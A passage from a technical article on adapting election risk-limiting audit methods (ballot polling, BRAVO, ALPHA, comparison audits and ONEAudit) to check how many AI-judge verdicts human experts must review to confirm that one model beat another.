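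It may also be possible to keep the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues show that, for a given schedule, the ratings depend on the verdicts only through each model's total wins. An evaluator could calculate how far all the totals could move without X losing first place, and then assert that each total lies within those limits. With ten models, that would take at most 20 assertions, each about an average. This is my suggestion rather than an established method, and X could still be first even if some of the assertions were false. The method would also be of little use for a leaderboard as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, because the limits would be so narrow that only a full count could confirm the assertions.

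An auditor could also test the ratings directly. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (Dey, Martin and Williams, 2024) gives a method for quantities defined by minimising an expected loss, which is roughly how software chooses Bradley–Terry ratings. One version remains valid no matter when the analyst stops collecting data. However, the method needs tuning in practice, and its guarantee depends on a condition about the data that the auditor would have to justify. SHANGRLA's tests need only random sampling and known limits on the numbers.

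### A judgment written in prose

Some evaluators give all the verdicts to another AI model and ask for an overall assessment. Suppose the model writes that A is more helpful, B is more careful, and A is better on balance. If experts then overturn 300 of the verdicts, nobody can work out whether A is still better, because nobody has specified how the verdicts determine that conclusion. Experts could not settle the question even by reviewing every item, so an audit could not fall back on a full count.

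The evaluator could create a rule by fixing the model, the prompt, the order of the verdicts and any random settings. A full count would then mean correcting every verdict and running the model again. Auditors would still have nothing to test on a sample, because a single changed verdict might reverse the conclusion. Blom and colleagues mention a similar problem with voting rules whose results depend on chance or on the order of counting. For these rules, there may be no set of linear assertions that guarantees the winner.

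Secrecy is a smaller obstacle. MLCommons doesn't reveal how it combines its panel's labels, to keep developers from using the method to get a perfect score. Experts could still audit the grades, because they would label the sampled responses themselves and the rule that turns labels into grades is public.

Parts of a prose assessment may be auditable in the same way. "A is more helpful" and "B is more careful" each become a two-way contest if experts judge which answer in each pair is more helpful and which is more careful. To audit "better on balance", the evaluator would have to decide how much weight to give helpfulness and care before seeing the results, then score every answer using those weights.

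## Sampling until the evidence is strong enough

Once an evaluator has restated "A beat B" as an average above one half, the experts still have to decide how many pairs to read. A risk-limiting audit lets the sample grow as needed, because the number required depends on A's true share, which nobody knows before the audit. If that share is 52 percent, an ordinary test at the 5 percent level, with its sample size fixed in advance, needs about 5,350 of the 20,000 pairs to have a 90 percent chance of confirming that A beat B. If the share is 60 percent, about 210 pairs are enough. If it is 51 percent, a test on 5,350 pairs will fail more often than it passes.

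### The trouble with looking twice

An ordinary test has a 5 percent error rate only if the experts look at it once, at a sample size they chose beforehand. If A and B are tied and the experts repeat the test after every batch, stopping as soon as it passes, each look adds another chance of a false finding. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for medical trials that compare two equally good treatments. With two equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false finding, in either direction, is 8 percent. It is 14 percent with five looks, 37 percent with 100 and 53 percent with 1,000.

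Ramdas and Wang point out in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that with most ordinary tests, a researcher who can keep collecting data is certain to get a false positive eventually. Even at a realistic sample size of 10,000 observations, stopping at the first positive result had more than double the intended error rate in simulations for *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

The earliest risk-limiting audits avoided the problem by fixing a schedule of rounds and dividing the permitted error among them. Most methods since about 2009 have instead used anytime-valid tests, according to *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021). The error bound of these tests holds no matter how often the auditors check the evidence or when they stop.

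### Betting against a wrong outcome

An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, before each reading, bets at even money that the experts will prefer A. In the running example, the gambler stakes 4 percent of the money in hand each time, so a reading for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.04 and a reading for B multiplies it by 0.96. If A and B are tied, the two readings are equally likely and the multipliers average exactly 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If B is ahead, the gambler loses on average. A large fortune is therefore strong evidence that A won.

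*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds a general theory on this idea. At a 5 percent risk limit, a fortune counts as large once it reaches 20 dollars. This threshold follows from Ville's inequality, a 1939 theorem with a short proof.

Suppose A did not win. The gambler quits on reaching 20 dollars, or after *n* readings otherwise. Let *q* be the chance of reaching 20 dollars. None of the bets has a positive expected gain, and quitting early cannot create one, so the gambler's average final wealth is at most 1. But the gambler finishes with at least 20 dollars with probability *q*, and never finishes in debt, so the average is at least 20*q*. Therefore

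20*q* ≤ 1, which means *q* ≤ 0.05.

The bound does not depend on *n*, so it holds however long the audit runs. For a risk limit of α, the gambler must reach 1/α dollars. The experts can also stop early and report the evidence they have, because one divided by the gambler's wealth is a valid p-value at any point. If the gambler has 8 dollars, the p-value is 0.125.

### BRAVO on the 20,000 pairs

BRAVO, introduced by Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), sets the gambler's stake from the reported result. If the reported winner's share is *s*, each ballot the auditors read as a vote for the winner multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2*s*, and each one they read as a vote for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − *s*). The method is a form of ballot polling, in which the auditors use the reported totals and their own readings but not the machine's reading of any individual ballot.

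If *k* of the first *n* readings favour A, the gambler's wealth is 1.04ᵏ × 0.96ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Taking logarithms turns the stopping rule into a straight line. The experts can confirm A when

*k* ≥ 0.51*n* + 37.4.

They need at least 77 readings, even if every one favours A. After 1,000 readings they need 548 to favour A, and after 4,000 they need 2,078.

The average length of the audit also follows from logarithms. The gambler has to raise the logarithm of wealth from 0 to ln 20, which is about 3.00. If A's true share is 52 percent, each reading adds on average

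0.52 ln 1.04 + 0.48 ln 0.96 ≈ 0.00080.

Dividing 3.00 by 0.00080 gives an average of about 3,740 readings, with a standard deviation of about 3,000 across audits. For a 60 to 40 result, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, the average gain is about 0.020, and the experts need only about 150 readings.

The general pattern is simple. With a margin of *m*, the multipliers are 1 + *m* and 1 − *m*, and a reading favours the winner with probability (1 + *m*)/2. For small *m*, ln(1 + *m*) is close to *m* − *m*²/2, and ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m* − *m*²/2. Substituting these gives an average gain of about *m*²/2 per reading, so

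expected readings ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / *m*².

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the expected sample size. In Stark's ALPHA paper, simulated BRAVO audits at a 5 percent risk limit have average sample sizes close to this formula's values when the reported vote share is exactly right.

| Winner's share | Margin | Readings by the formula | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 150 | 149 |
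| 55% | 10% | 599 | 598 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,745 | 3,590 |
| 51% | 2% | 14,979 | 14,930 |
| 50.5% | 1% | 59,915 | 58,266 |

A stricter risk limit adds far fewer readings than a smaller margin does. In the running example, lowering the limit from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the average number of readings from about 3,740 to about 5,750.

The total number of items does not appear in the formula. Lindeman and Stark calculated that a ballot-polling audit with a 10 percent risk limit could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where he had 61.1 percent of the vote, by checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots. Across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, Lindeman and colleagues put the median expected sample at 307 ballots.

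The table assumes that auditors draw with replacement, so they may draw the same ballot twice. With only 20,000 pairs, the experts would do better to draw each pair at most once and adjust the odds after each draw. If 540 of the first 1,000 readings favour A, then in an overall tie A would win only 9,460 of the remaining 19,000 pairs, or 49.8 percent, so a fair bet on A has to pay slightly better than even money. In Stark's simulations with 20,000 ballots and a winner on 51 percent, a version of BRAVO that makes this adjustment and assumes the correct share needed 7,702 readings on average, about half the figure in the table.

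### Reading in batches

Auditors usually draw ballots in rounds, because it is easier to fetch a few hundred at once and divide them among several people. If they apply BRAVO's rule only at the end of each round, they can miss the moment when the evidence was strong enough. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with rounds of 20 ballots. The gambler reaches the target at the 22nd ballot but is below it at the 40th and the 60th. Auditors who know only the totals continue to 80 ballots, while those who kept the ballots in the order of the draw can stop after 40, because reaching the target at any point is enough.

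Zagórski and colleagues designed new rules for audits in rounds. For the state margins in the 2016 US presidential election, these rules needed about half as many ballots as end-of-round BRAVO to have a 90 percent chance of stopping after one round, and 15 to 29 percent fewer than the version of BRAVO that preserves ballot order. Stark objects that the method does not work if some ballots have no vote for either candidate. An evaluator could therefore use it only if the experts had to choose a winner in every pair, without ties.

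When experts read in parallel, the order in which they finish can also bias the result. Lindeman and Stark warn that auditors who sort a batch by precinct must read all of it before deciding whether to stop, or the early precincts will count for too much. Similarly, experts will probably finish pairs of short answers first, and if A does better on those, the first few hundred readings will exaggerate A's lead. The experts can avoid this by completing the batch before deciding whether to stop, or by entering the readings in the order the pairs were drawn.

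### When the reported share is wrong

BRAVO limits the risk even if the reported share is badly wrong, but it may then fail to confirm a correct winner. Suppose the reported margin is *r* and the true margin is *t*. The gambler's average gain per reading, on the logarithmic scale, is then about

*r*(*t* − *r*/2).

This is negative when the true margin is less than half the reported margin. The gambler is right that A is ahead, but bets so much on each reading that the losses outweigh the gains.

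In the running example, this happens when A's true share is below 51 percent. Suppose the AI judge wrongly favours A in 300 more pairs than it wrongly favours B, so A still wins, but by 10,100 to 9,900. If the experts run BRAVO using A's reported share of 52 percent and draw with replacement, they have only about a 22 percent chance of ever confirming A. A judge that is biased towards the better model can easily cause this, because it picks the right winner but exaggerates the lead.

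A reported share that is too low is less serious, but it makes the gambler bet too cautiously. If the true share is 60 percent and the reported share is 52 percent, BRAVO needs 413 readings on average instead of 149.

The simplest protection is to bet as if the reported share were slightly lower. Lindeman and Stark subtract one percentage point in their examples. Betting on 51 percent instead of 52 lowers the true share at which BRAVO starts to fail from 51 percent to about 50.5. If the reported share was right, it also raises the average number of readings from about 3,740 to about 5,000.

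### ALPHA

Stark's ALPHA deals with the problem by updating the bet after every reading. Let *T*ⱼ be the gambler's wealth after reading *j*, starting from *T*₀ = 1. The rule is

*T*ⱼ = *T*ⱼ₋₁ × (1/*u*) × [ *X*ⱼ ηⱼ/μⱼ + (*u* − *X*ⱼ)(*u* − ηⱼ)/(*u* − μⱼ) ].

*X*ⱼ is the assorter's value for item *j*, and *u* is the largest value the assorter can take. μⱼ is what the remaining items would average if the overall average were exactly one half. ηⱼ is the auditors' estimate of what the remaining items actually average, which they must make before seeing item *j*.

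When a contest has two models and the sample is drawn with replacement, *u* is 1 and μⱼ is always one half. A reading for A multiplies wealth by 2ηⱼ, a reading for B multiplies it by 2(1 − ηⱼ), and a tie leaves it unchanged. If ηⱼ is fixed at the reported share, the test is BRAVO.

Stark suggests an estimate that starts at the reported share, η₀, and moves towards the sample:

ηⱼ = (*d*η₀ + the sum of the first *j* − 1 values) / (*d* + *j* − 1).

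The reported share counts as much as *d* readings. With *d* at 100 and a reported share of 52 percent, the estimate rises to (52 + 60)/200, or 56 percent, if 60 of the first 100 readings favour A. The next multipliers are 1.12 and 0.88. Auditors also keep ηⱼ slightly above μⱼ, so that they always bet on the reported winner. *Doing More With Less* describes an estimate of this kind as the default in the SHANGRLA software.

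Changing the bet does not weaken the guarantee. If the remaining items really average μⱼ, the expected multiplier is ηⱼ/*u* + (*u* − ηⱼ)/*u*, which equals 1 whatever ηⱼ is. Auditors can even switch estimation methods halfway through, as long as each estimate depends only on earlier readings.

The gambler's money grows fastest in the long run when the estimate equals the true share, which is why BRAVO does so well when the report is exactly right. The gambler shouldn't choose the bet with the highest expected payout, because that means staking everything on A every time, and one reading for B would leave them with nothing for the rest of the audit.

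Stark simulated both methods 1,000 times for each combination of true and reported shares, drawing with replacement. These are the average numbers of readings when the true share is 52 percent and the risk limit is 5 percent.

| Reported share | BRAVO | ALPHA, *d* = 10 | ALPHA, *d* = 100 | ALPHA, *d* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 4,959 | 5,547 | 4,889 | 4,490 |
| 52% | 3,590 | 5,584 | 4,882 | 4,127 |
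| 53% | 4,583 | 5,594 | 4,854 | 4,091 |
| 55% | over 10 million in some runs | 5,660 | 4,996 | 4,941 |
| 60% | over 10 million in some runs | 5,797 | 6,020 | 15,609 |
| 70% | over 10 million in some runs | 6,628 | 12,620 | 79,707 |

When the reported share is right, ALPHA with *d* = 1,000 requires 15 percent more reading than BRAVO. When the reported share is far too high, a small *d* greatly reduces the reading. An evaluator who has checked a judge many times might reasonably choose 1,000, while 10 or 100 seems wiser for a new judge. A poor choice of *d* only makes the audit longer.

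No setting is best for every contest. Huang, Rivest and colleagues compared a wider range of methods and found that BRAVO was the best method when auditors roughly knew the true margin, and that tuning a method for close contests made it worse for clear ones. They thought the choice among reasonable methods mattered little compared with practical issues such as how officials store the ballots.

### From bets to a range of plausible shares

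Waudby-Smith and colleagues write the gambler's multiplier as

1 + λⱼ(*X*ⱼ − μⱼ),

where λⱼ sets the size of the bet. This is the same family of tests as ALPHA. Choosing an estimate ηⱼ is equivalent to choosing

λⱼ = (ηⱼ/μⱼ − 1) / (*u* − μⱼ).

With an estimate of 52 percent, λⱼ is 0.08 and the multipliers are again 1.04 and 0.96.

One of their methods, SqKelly, doesn't use the reported share. It divides the starting dollar among many gamblers with different stakes, giving more to the cautious ones, who do best in close contests. The combined fortune is fair if every gambler's bets are. In Stark's simulations with 20,000 ballots and no repeated draws, SqKelly needed 4,844 readings on average when the winner had 52 percent of the vote. ALPHA needed 3,726 with a reported share of 55 percent and *d* = 100. When the winner had 60 percent, they were almost equal, with 181 and 184.

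The same bets can estimate A's share. The auditors run one game for each possible average and discard a value when the gambler betting against it reaches 20 dollars. The gambler betting against the true value has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The remaining values form a *confidence sequence*, a range that the auditors recalculate after each reading. It has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true average throughout the audit. The auditors confirm A when the whole range lies above one half.

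Waudby-Smith and colleagues tried this on the hand-counted results of Canada's 2019 election. In the district of Waterloo, the Liberal candidate received 31,085 of 63,708 votes against several opponents. A simulated audit confirmed the win after about 160 ballots, when the lower limit had passed one half against every opponent.

For an AI evaluation, the range adds useful information at no extra risk. If its lower limit reaches 51.5 percent, the experts can confirm both that A won and that A won at least 51.5 percent of the pairs. They can also keep reading after confirming that A won, to narrow the range.

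Survey researchers have adopted the same approach for experiments in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) found that allowing researchers to stop early often saved more than a quarter of the sample on average, compared with fixing its size in advance. The method estimates effects using regressions, so its guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows. An audit's guarantee is exact at any sample size because every assorter value lies between known limits.

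### What polling offers an evaluator

Ballot polling does not require trust in any individual AI verdict, because experts judge the sampled pairs independently. They need only the name of the reported winner from the AI judge. This makes polling a good choice for a new judge, or for a panel whose individual verdicts were not saved.

The number of readings needed depends mainly on the margin. If reading a pair takes ten minutes, ALPHA's average of 3,726 readings would take about 620 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 20,000 pairs. An evaluation with 100 times as many pairs and the same margin would need about 5,000 readings, a third more. But at a margin of 1 percent, even BRAVO with an exactly correct reported share would need about 60,000 readings, or 10,000 hours. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*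 (2026), polling takes drastically more work at margins below 1 percent.

Ties also add work, because the experts have to read them even though they barely change the gambler's wealth. In one of Stark's simulations, with 500,000 ballots and a winner with 52 percent of the valid votes, the average sample grew from 4,156 ballots when a tenth of all ballots were blank to 7,161 when half were.

Election officials often find it less work to count every ballot once the sample reaches 5 to 15 percent of the total, because finding single ballots in boxes is slow. When Stark simulated audits that switched to a full count after 2,000 of 20,000 ballots, the average number of readings under ALPHA for a winner with 52 percent of the vote rose from 3,726 to 14,429. Evaluators don't have this reason to stop sampling, because a computer can retrieve any pair of answers for the experts immediately.

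The method also extends to claims about several contests at once. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) applies the same 1/α threshold to the claim that a party won a majority of the seats in a parliament, such as 272 of the 543 in India's lower house. An evaluator could use the same approach to test whether A is better than B on most of 50 topics.

Polling is wasteful when the judge is accurate, though. Even if the experts agree with the judge on nearly every pair they read, the test doesn't use that agreement, so they still need thousands of readings to confirm a 52 percent share.

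## Checking machine verdicts one by one

In a comparison audit, the experts read a random sample of pairs, as they would in ballot polling, but they also compare each of their verdicts with the one the AI judge recorded and enter the difference in the test. The Merced auditors worked this way, which is why 198 ballots were enough to confirm a margin of 2.7 percent, when polling would probably have taken thousands.

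The gambler and the 20-dollar target stay the same. Stark notes in the ALPHA paper that polling and comparison audits differ only in the number they assign to each ballot.

### From differences to an average

Let *c*ᵢ be the assorter's value for the machine verdict on item *i*, and *b*ᵢ its value for the reference reading. The overstatement is

ωᵢ = *c*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ.

The overstatement is 1 if the judge chose A and the experts choose B, −1 if the judge chose B and the experts choose A, and 0 if they agree.

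Stark turns these differences into an assorter. The average reference value equals the average machine value minus the average overstatement. The reported margin *v* is twice the average machine value minus 1, so the average machine value is 1/2 + *v*/2. So the average reference value is above 1/2 exactly when the average overstatement is below *v*/2. In the running example, that limit is 0.02, or 400 reversed verdicts in 20,000, as before.

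An overstatement can be negative, but the test needs non-negative numbers. If *u* is the assorter's largest possible value, no overstatement can exceed *u*, so 1 − ω/*u* is never negative. Its average is above 1 − *v*/(2*u*) exactly when A won. Dividing by 2 − *v*/*u* moves that threshold to one half, which gives the comparison assorter:

(1 − ω/*u*) / (2 − *v*/*u*).

For the 20,000 pairs, *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.04, so each pair scores (1 − ω)/1.96. The table shows the possible scores and how each affects the gambler's wealth under the largest bet the test allows (λ = 2) and under a smaller one (λ = 0.4).

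| Judge | Experts | Score | Multiplier, λ = 2 | Multiplier, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Same as the judge | 0.5102 | 1.020 | 1.004 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| A | Tie | 0.2551 | 0.510 | 0.902 |
| B | Tie | 0.7653 | 1.531 | 1.106 |
| B | A | 1.0204 | 2.041 | 1.208 |

### The largest bet

A pair on which the experts agree with the judge scores only 0.0102 above one half. But if the judge is accurate, the gambler makes this gain on almost every reading, whichever model won the pair. With the largest bet, each agreement multiplies wealth by 1.0204, and 1.0204¹⁴⁹ is just over 20. The experts can therefore confirm A after 149 readings if they find no errors by the judge, compared with an average of about 3,740 readings for BRAVO.

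Spertus (2023), in *COBRA*, gives the general formula for a sample without errors:

readings = ln(1/α) / ln(2/(2 − *v*)),

which is about 2 ln(1/α)/*v* when the margin is small. Halving the margin therefore only doubles the work, instead of quadrupling it as in polling. At a 1 percent margin, 598 clean readings would do, whereas polling needs about 60,000.

The largest bet is risky, though, because the gambler loses everything if the experts find one pair that the judge wrongly gave to A. No later reading can restore the gambler's wealth, so only a full count can then confirm A. This is almost the same as the earlier rule of ordering a full count after any error, which is why the number 149 appears again. Even if the judge wrongly gave A just one pair in 1,000 and made no other mistakes, the experts would have a 14 percent chance of finding such a pair in their first 149 readings.

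Spertus therefore looked for the bet that makes the gambler's money grow fastest when the machine makes some errors. Suppose the only errors are reversed verdicts in the winner's favour, at a rate *p*. The best bet then simplifies to

λ = 2 − 4*p*/*v*.

In the running example, A's lead would disappear if 2 percent of the pairs were reversed. If 1 percent are reversed, the best bet is half the maximum.

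Spertus simulated audits of 10,000 ballots with a 5 percent margin and a 5 percent risk limit. With the best bet, the average sample was 119 ballots when the machine made no errors, 146 when it reversed 0.1 percent of the votes in the winner's favour, 242 at 0.5 percent, 482 at 1 percent and 1,283 at 1.5 percent. Bets designed for polling needed 4,559 ballots even without errors, because they stake only about a fortieth of the maximum on a nearly certain outcome.

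Auditors don't know the error rate beforehand, so they can't calculate the best bet exactly. Spertus suggests guessing the rate from past audits, updating the guess as the readings come in, or splitting the gambler's money among bets suited to different error rates.

### Judges that err often

Those simulations stop at an error rate of 1.5 percent, which is high for a ballot scanner but very low for an AI judge. Spertus also leaves out errors against the winner because they hardly affect the best bet at such rates, but an AI judge may make hundreds of errors in each direction.

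Suppose the judge reverses a share *e* of all verdicts, with half the reversals favouring A and half favouring B, so that A's true margin is still *m*. For small margins, the best bet increases the logarithm of the gambler's wealth by about *d*²/(2*s*²) per reading, where *d* is how far the average score is above one half and *s*² is the variance of the scores.

For polling, this gives the previous section's rate of *m*²/2. With comparison, *d* is about *m*/4. The overstatement is 1 or −1 on a share *e* of the pairs and 0 on the rest, so its variance is *e*. The assorter divides by about 2, which makes the variance of the scores *e*/4. The growth is then

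(*m*²/16) / (2 × *e*/4) = *m*²/(8*e*).

Dividing the polling rate by this one gives

comparison sample ≈ 4*e* × polling sample.

A judge that errs on 10 percent of pairs reduces the average number of readings needed from about 3,740 to about 1,500. At 25 percent, the plain comparison needs as many readings as ignoring the judge, and above that it needs more, because subtracting the judge's verdicts from the readings then adds more noise than it removes.

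The approximation underestimates the number of readings needed when the error rate is close to the margin. For the judge that is right on 96 percent of pairs, with errors that cancel out, it gives 600 readings, while an exact calculation gives about 660.

These figures depend on the judge's errors cancelling out. If the judge errs on 10 percent of pairs but wrongly favours A in 300 more pairs than it wrongly favours B, A's true margin is 1 percent instead of 4. The experts, drawing with replacement, would then need about 24,000 readings rather than 1,500. A comparison audit removes most of the noise in the sample, but a close contest still requires many readings.

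### Giving the verdict less weight

Ballot polling ignores the judge's verdict, and the plain comparison subtracts all of it. When the judge is mediocre, an evaluator can do better than either method by subtracting only part of the verdict.

The evaluator knows all 20,000 verdicts and therefore their exact average, 0.52. Before the audit, the evaluator can move each verdict towards that average. With a weight of 0.6, a verdict for A counts as 0.52 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.808 instead of 1, and a verdict for B counts as 0.52 − 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.208 instead of 0. The adjusted verdicts still average 0.52, so the experts can use them in place of *c*ᵢ, and the test remains valid with the same formula.

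Let *r* be the correlation between the machine verdict and the reference reading. If the two have the same variance, a weight of *k* makes the variance

1 − 2*kr* + *k*²

times what it would be under polling. A weight of 0 gives 1, which is polling. A weight of 1 gives 2 − 2*r*, which is the plain comparison. The best weight is *r* itself, which gives 1 − *r*². With balanced errors and a close contest, *r* is about 1 − 2*e*, so a judge that errs on 20 percent of pairs has a correlation of 0.6 and saves 36 percent of the readings.

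These are the approximate averages for the running example, where polling needs about 3,740.

| Error rate | Correlation | Plain comparison | Weighted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3,740 | 2,800 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4,500 | 3,150 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 6,000 | 3,600 |

The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from earlier work, but a moderate error in the estimate adds little variance. Using a weight of 0.8 when the correlation is 0.6 leaves 68 percent of the variance instead of 64 percent. The risk limit holds for any weight chosen before the draw.

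Election auditors have little use for this adjustment because their scanners are usually right. Applying it to an AI judge is an inference from the election methods, not an established audit procedure. However, *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a closely related method to monitor AI judges, a "prediction-powered e-value" that combines an inexpensive predictor with a betting test.

### How much reading can a judge save?

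Statisticians who estimate averages have arrived at the same factor, 1 − *r*². Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study the case where an evaluator has a few expert labels and a large number of AI verdicts. A method called prediction-powered inference first averages the AI verdicts, then corrects that average by the mean difference between experts and judge in the labelled sample. With the best weight on the AI verdicts, each expert label is worth at most

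1 / (1 − *r*²)

labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator does better under their assumptions. In particular, more AI verdicts can't raise the limit, because the uncertainty that remains comes from the expert sample.

Their best-known result is that the judge can save at most half of the labels, because *r*² is at most 0.5. This holds when the evaluated model's true score is at least as high as the judge's rate of agreement with the experts, and that rate is at least one half.

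A judge can seem accurate and still save little. Suppose experts pass 90 percent of a model's answers, and a judge passes a random 90 percent of them regardless of content. The judge agrees with the experts 82 percent of the time and, on average, gives the right pass rate. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs, so it saves nothing.

The limit of two doesn't cover the running example, because the judge is right on 80 percent of pairs, well above A's true score of 52 percent, which is its share of wins. The general formula still gives a factor of only 1.56 for this judge. With balanced errors in a close contest, a judge must err on fewer than about 15 percent of pairs for the factor to exceed two. At an error rate of 10 percent, the factor is 2.8.

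Current evaluators should therefore expect modest savings on hard tasks, although the paper tested models that are now old. On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85 percent of the time, and the best possible factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor was often well below two. It exceeded two only when strong judges evaluated Llama2-7b, a much weaker model.

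Letting the judge report a probability instead of a firm verdict helped somewhat, but the overall gain didn't exceed a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Dorner and colleagues point to several ways around the limit. If judging a task is much easier than doing it, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model it judges. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

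The proof also assumes that the evaluator draws the labelled items independently and uniformly, a condition that a later version of the paper states more explicitly. An evaluator could instead label more of the items where the result is hardest to predict. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a surrogate model to do this and reports a mean squared error up to 28 percent lower than with uniform sampling. Uniform sampling would need roughly 39 percent more labels to match that maximum reduction. An audit could do the same, since ALPHA can handle unequal chances of selection as long as the auditors know those chances and correct for them.

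None of these methods lets an evaluator stop consulting people. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies leaderboards that choose what to sample as feedback comes in. Its inference stays valid with vanishing amounts of human feedback if the judge is perfect, but people must keep providing it if the judge is imperfect.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to audits, because the bound applies to estimates and an audit can stop at any time. But when the margin is small, the expected length of an audit depends on the same variance, so a judge with a 20 percent error rate probably won't cut the experts' work tenfold.

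### When only totals survive

A comparison audit needs a verdict for each item, but sometimes the system has kept only totals. To protect voters' privacy, many US voting systems are designed so that a precinct ballot can't be linked to its electronic record. An AI company might publish how often A won on each topic without releasing the individual verdicts.

The older solution is batch comparison. Auditors draw whole batches at random, count every ballot in them by hand and compare their totals with the machine's, as officials did in Marin County. This is a lot of work, because one draw may mean reading a thousand ballots. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballots.

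Stark (2023), in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, introduced ONEAudit, a way to sample single ballots instead. The total overstatement is the sum of the machine values minus the sum of the reference values, so auditors can make up machine records for individual ballots without changing it, provided these add up to the reported totals. If a precinct reported 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, every ballot there gets a value of 0.9. The same reasoning justifies moving an AI judge's verdicts towards their average.

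Stark's example has 20,000 ballots and a 5 percent margin. Half of the ballots have individual records, and the other half come from ten precincts that report only totals. In one version, each precinct splits 900 to 100, with five favoring the winner and five the loser. In the other, each splits 990 to 10. These are the expected sample sizes at a 5 percent risk limit if the reported results are accurate.

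| Method | 900–100 precincts | 990–10 precincts |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot polling | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Batch comparison | 7,250 | 5,300 |
| ONEAudit | 800 | 170 |
| Individual records for every ballot | 125 | 125 |

ONEAudit works best when the ballots in a group are alike, because the group average is then close to the true value of each ballot. If auditors use only the overall total, every ballot gets the same value and the method is the same as ballot polling. For Georgia's audit, Stark estimates that about 1,300 ballots would have been enough.

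*Dice, but don't slice* (Spertus, Glazer and Stark, 2025) later improved the bets and reduced the expected work by 70 to 85 percent in simulated elections. For San Francisco's 2024 mayoral race, the expected sample fell from about 200 ballots to about 100. Drawing a separate sample from each group increased the work by about 25 percent on average.

For an AI evaluation, the savings depend on how much A's win rate varies between topics. Suppose A wins 92 percent of the pairs on half the topics and 12 percent on the others. With accurate totals, the experts would need about 1,340 readings instead of 3,740. But if the win rates were 62 and 42 percent, they would need about 3,600. Two versions of the same model will probably be closer to the second case, so an evaluator who wants to compare them should save every verdict.

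### Counting mismatches

A simpler comparison checks only whether each machine verdict is right. *Doing More With Less* analyzes how such an audit performs. The auditors need a number *V* such that the outcome can't be wrong unless at least *V* records are wrong. They then use the required-share assorter to test whether the mismatch rate is below *v*′, which is *V* divided by the number of items.

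*Doing More With Less* reports simulations with 10,000 ballots and a *v*′ of 2 percent, the value in the running example. The audits sampled an average of 152 ballots when there were no mismatches, 294 when 0.3 percent of the records were wrong, and 1,321 when 1 percent were. When the mismatch rate is close to *v*′, the audit usually becomes a full count.

With this method, auditors don't need to know how each error affects the result. This matters for the single transferable vote, a system that fills several seats by transferring votes between candidates according to voters' rankings. Before this method, nobody had an efficient risk-limiting audit for such contests with more than two seats. In the four-seat Greater Pollok ward in Glasgow, with 8,869 ballots, changing the outcome would provably take at least 161 wrong records. In simulations, an audit needed 168 ballots if every record was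 right and 349 if 0.3 percent were wrong.

The operator of a Bradley–Terry leaderboard, whose ratings don't reduce to simple averages, could use this method only after proving that no set of fewer than *V* wrong verdicts could change the leader. The search by Huang, Shen and colleagues doesn't prove this, because it may miss the smallest set that would change the leader. It is hard to see how anyone could prove such a bound for a language model that writes an overall assessment from many verdicts.

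The judge would also have to be very accurate. If it agrees with experts on 85 percent of pairs, as GPT-4 did on MT-bench, a mismatch audit of a two-model contest can succeed without a full count only when A's reported share is above 65 percent. With a lead that large, ballot polling would need fewer than 100 readings.

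## Judgments built up in layers

In an evaluation tree, the judge answers small questions at the bottom, called leaves. Each node above combines the answers below it, up to the verdict at the root. Experts can read a random sample of leaves as easily as a random sample of pairs, but what they learn about the verdict depends on how the nodes combine the answers.

Layers are easiest to audit when each one only adds up the totals below it. A state adds precinct totals to get county totals, and adds those to get the statewide result. Anyone with the precinct figures can repeat the sums, and a ballot counts for one vote in the statewide result however many subtotals it passes through. Auditors can therefore ignore the layers and sample from all the ballots in the state. The same is true if the evaluator in the running example sorts the 20,000 pairs into 50 topics of 400 and adds up the topic totals,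 because erasing A's lead still takes a net 400 wrong verdicts.

Now suppose the evaluator counts topics instead. The model that wins more pairs in a topic wins that topic, and the model that wins more topics is judged better. A wins 26 topics to B's 24, and its closest win is by 202 pairs to 198. If experts overturn three of A's verdicts in that topic, B wins it by 201 to 199 and the models are level at 25 topics each. A may still have 52 percent of the pairs, but three wrong verdicts can now erase its lead, compared with 400 when the evaluator counted pairs.

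### Confirming enough of the middle layer

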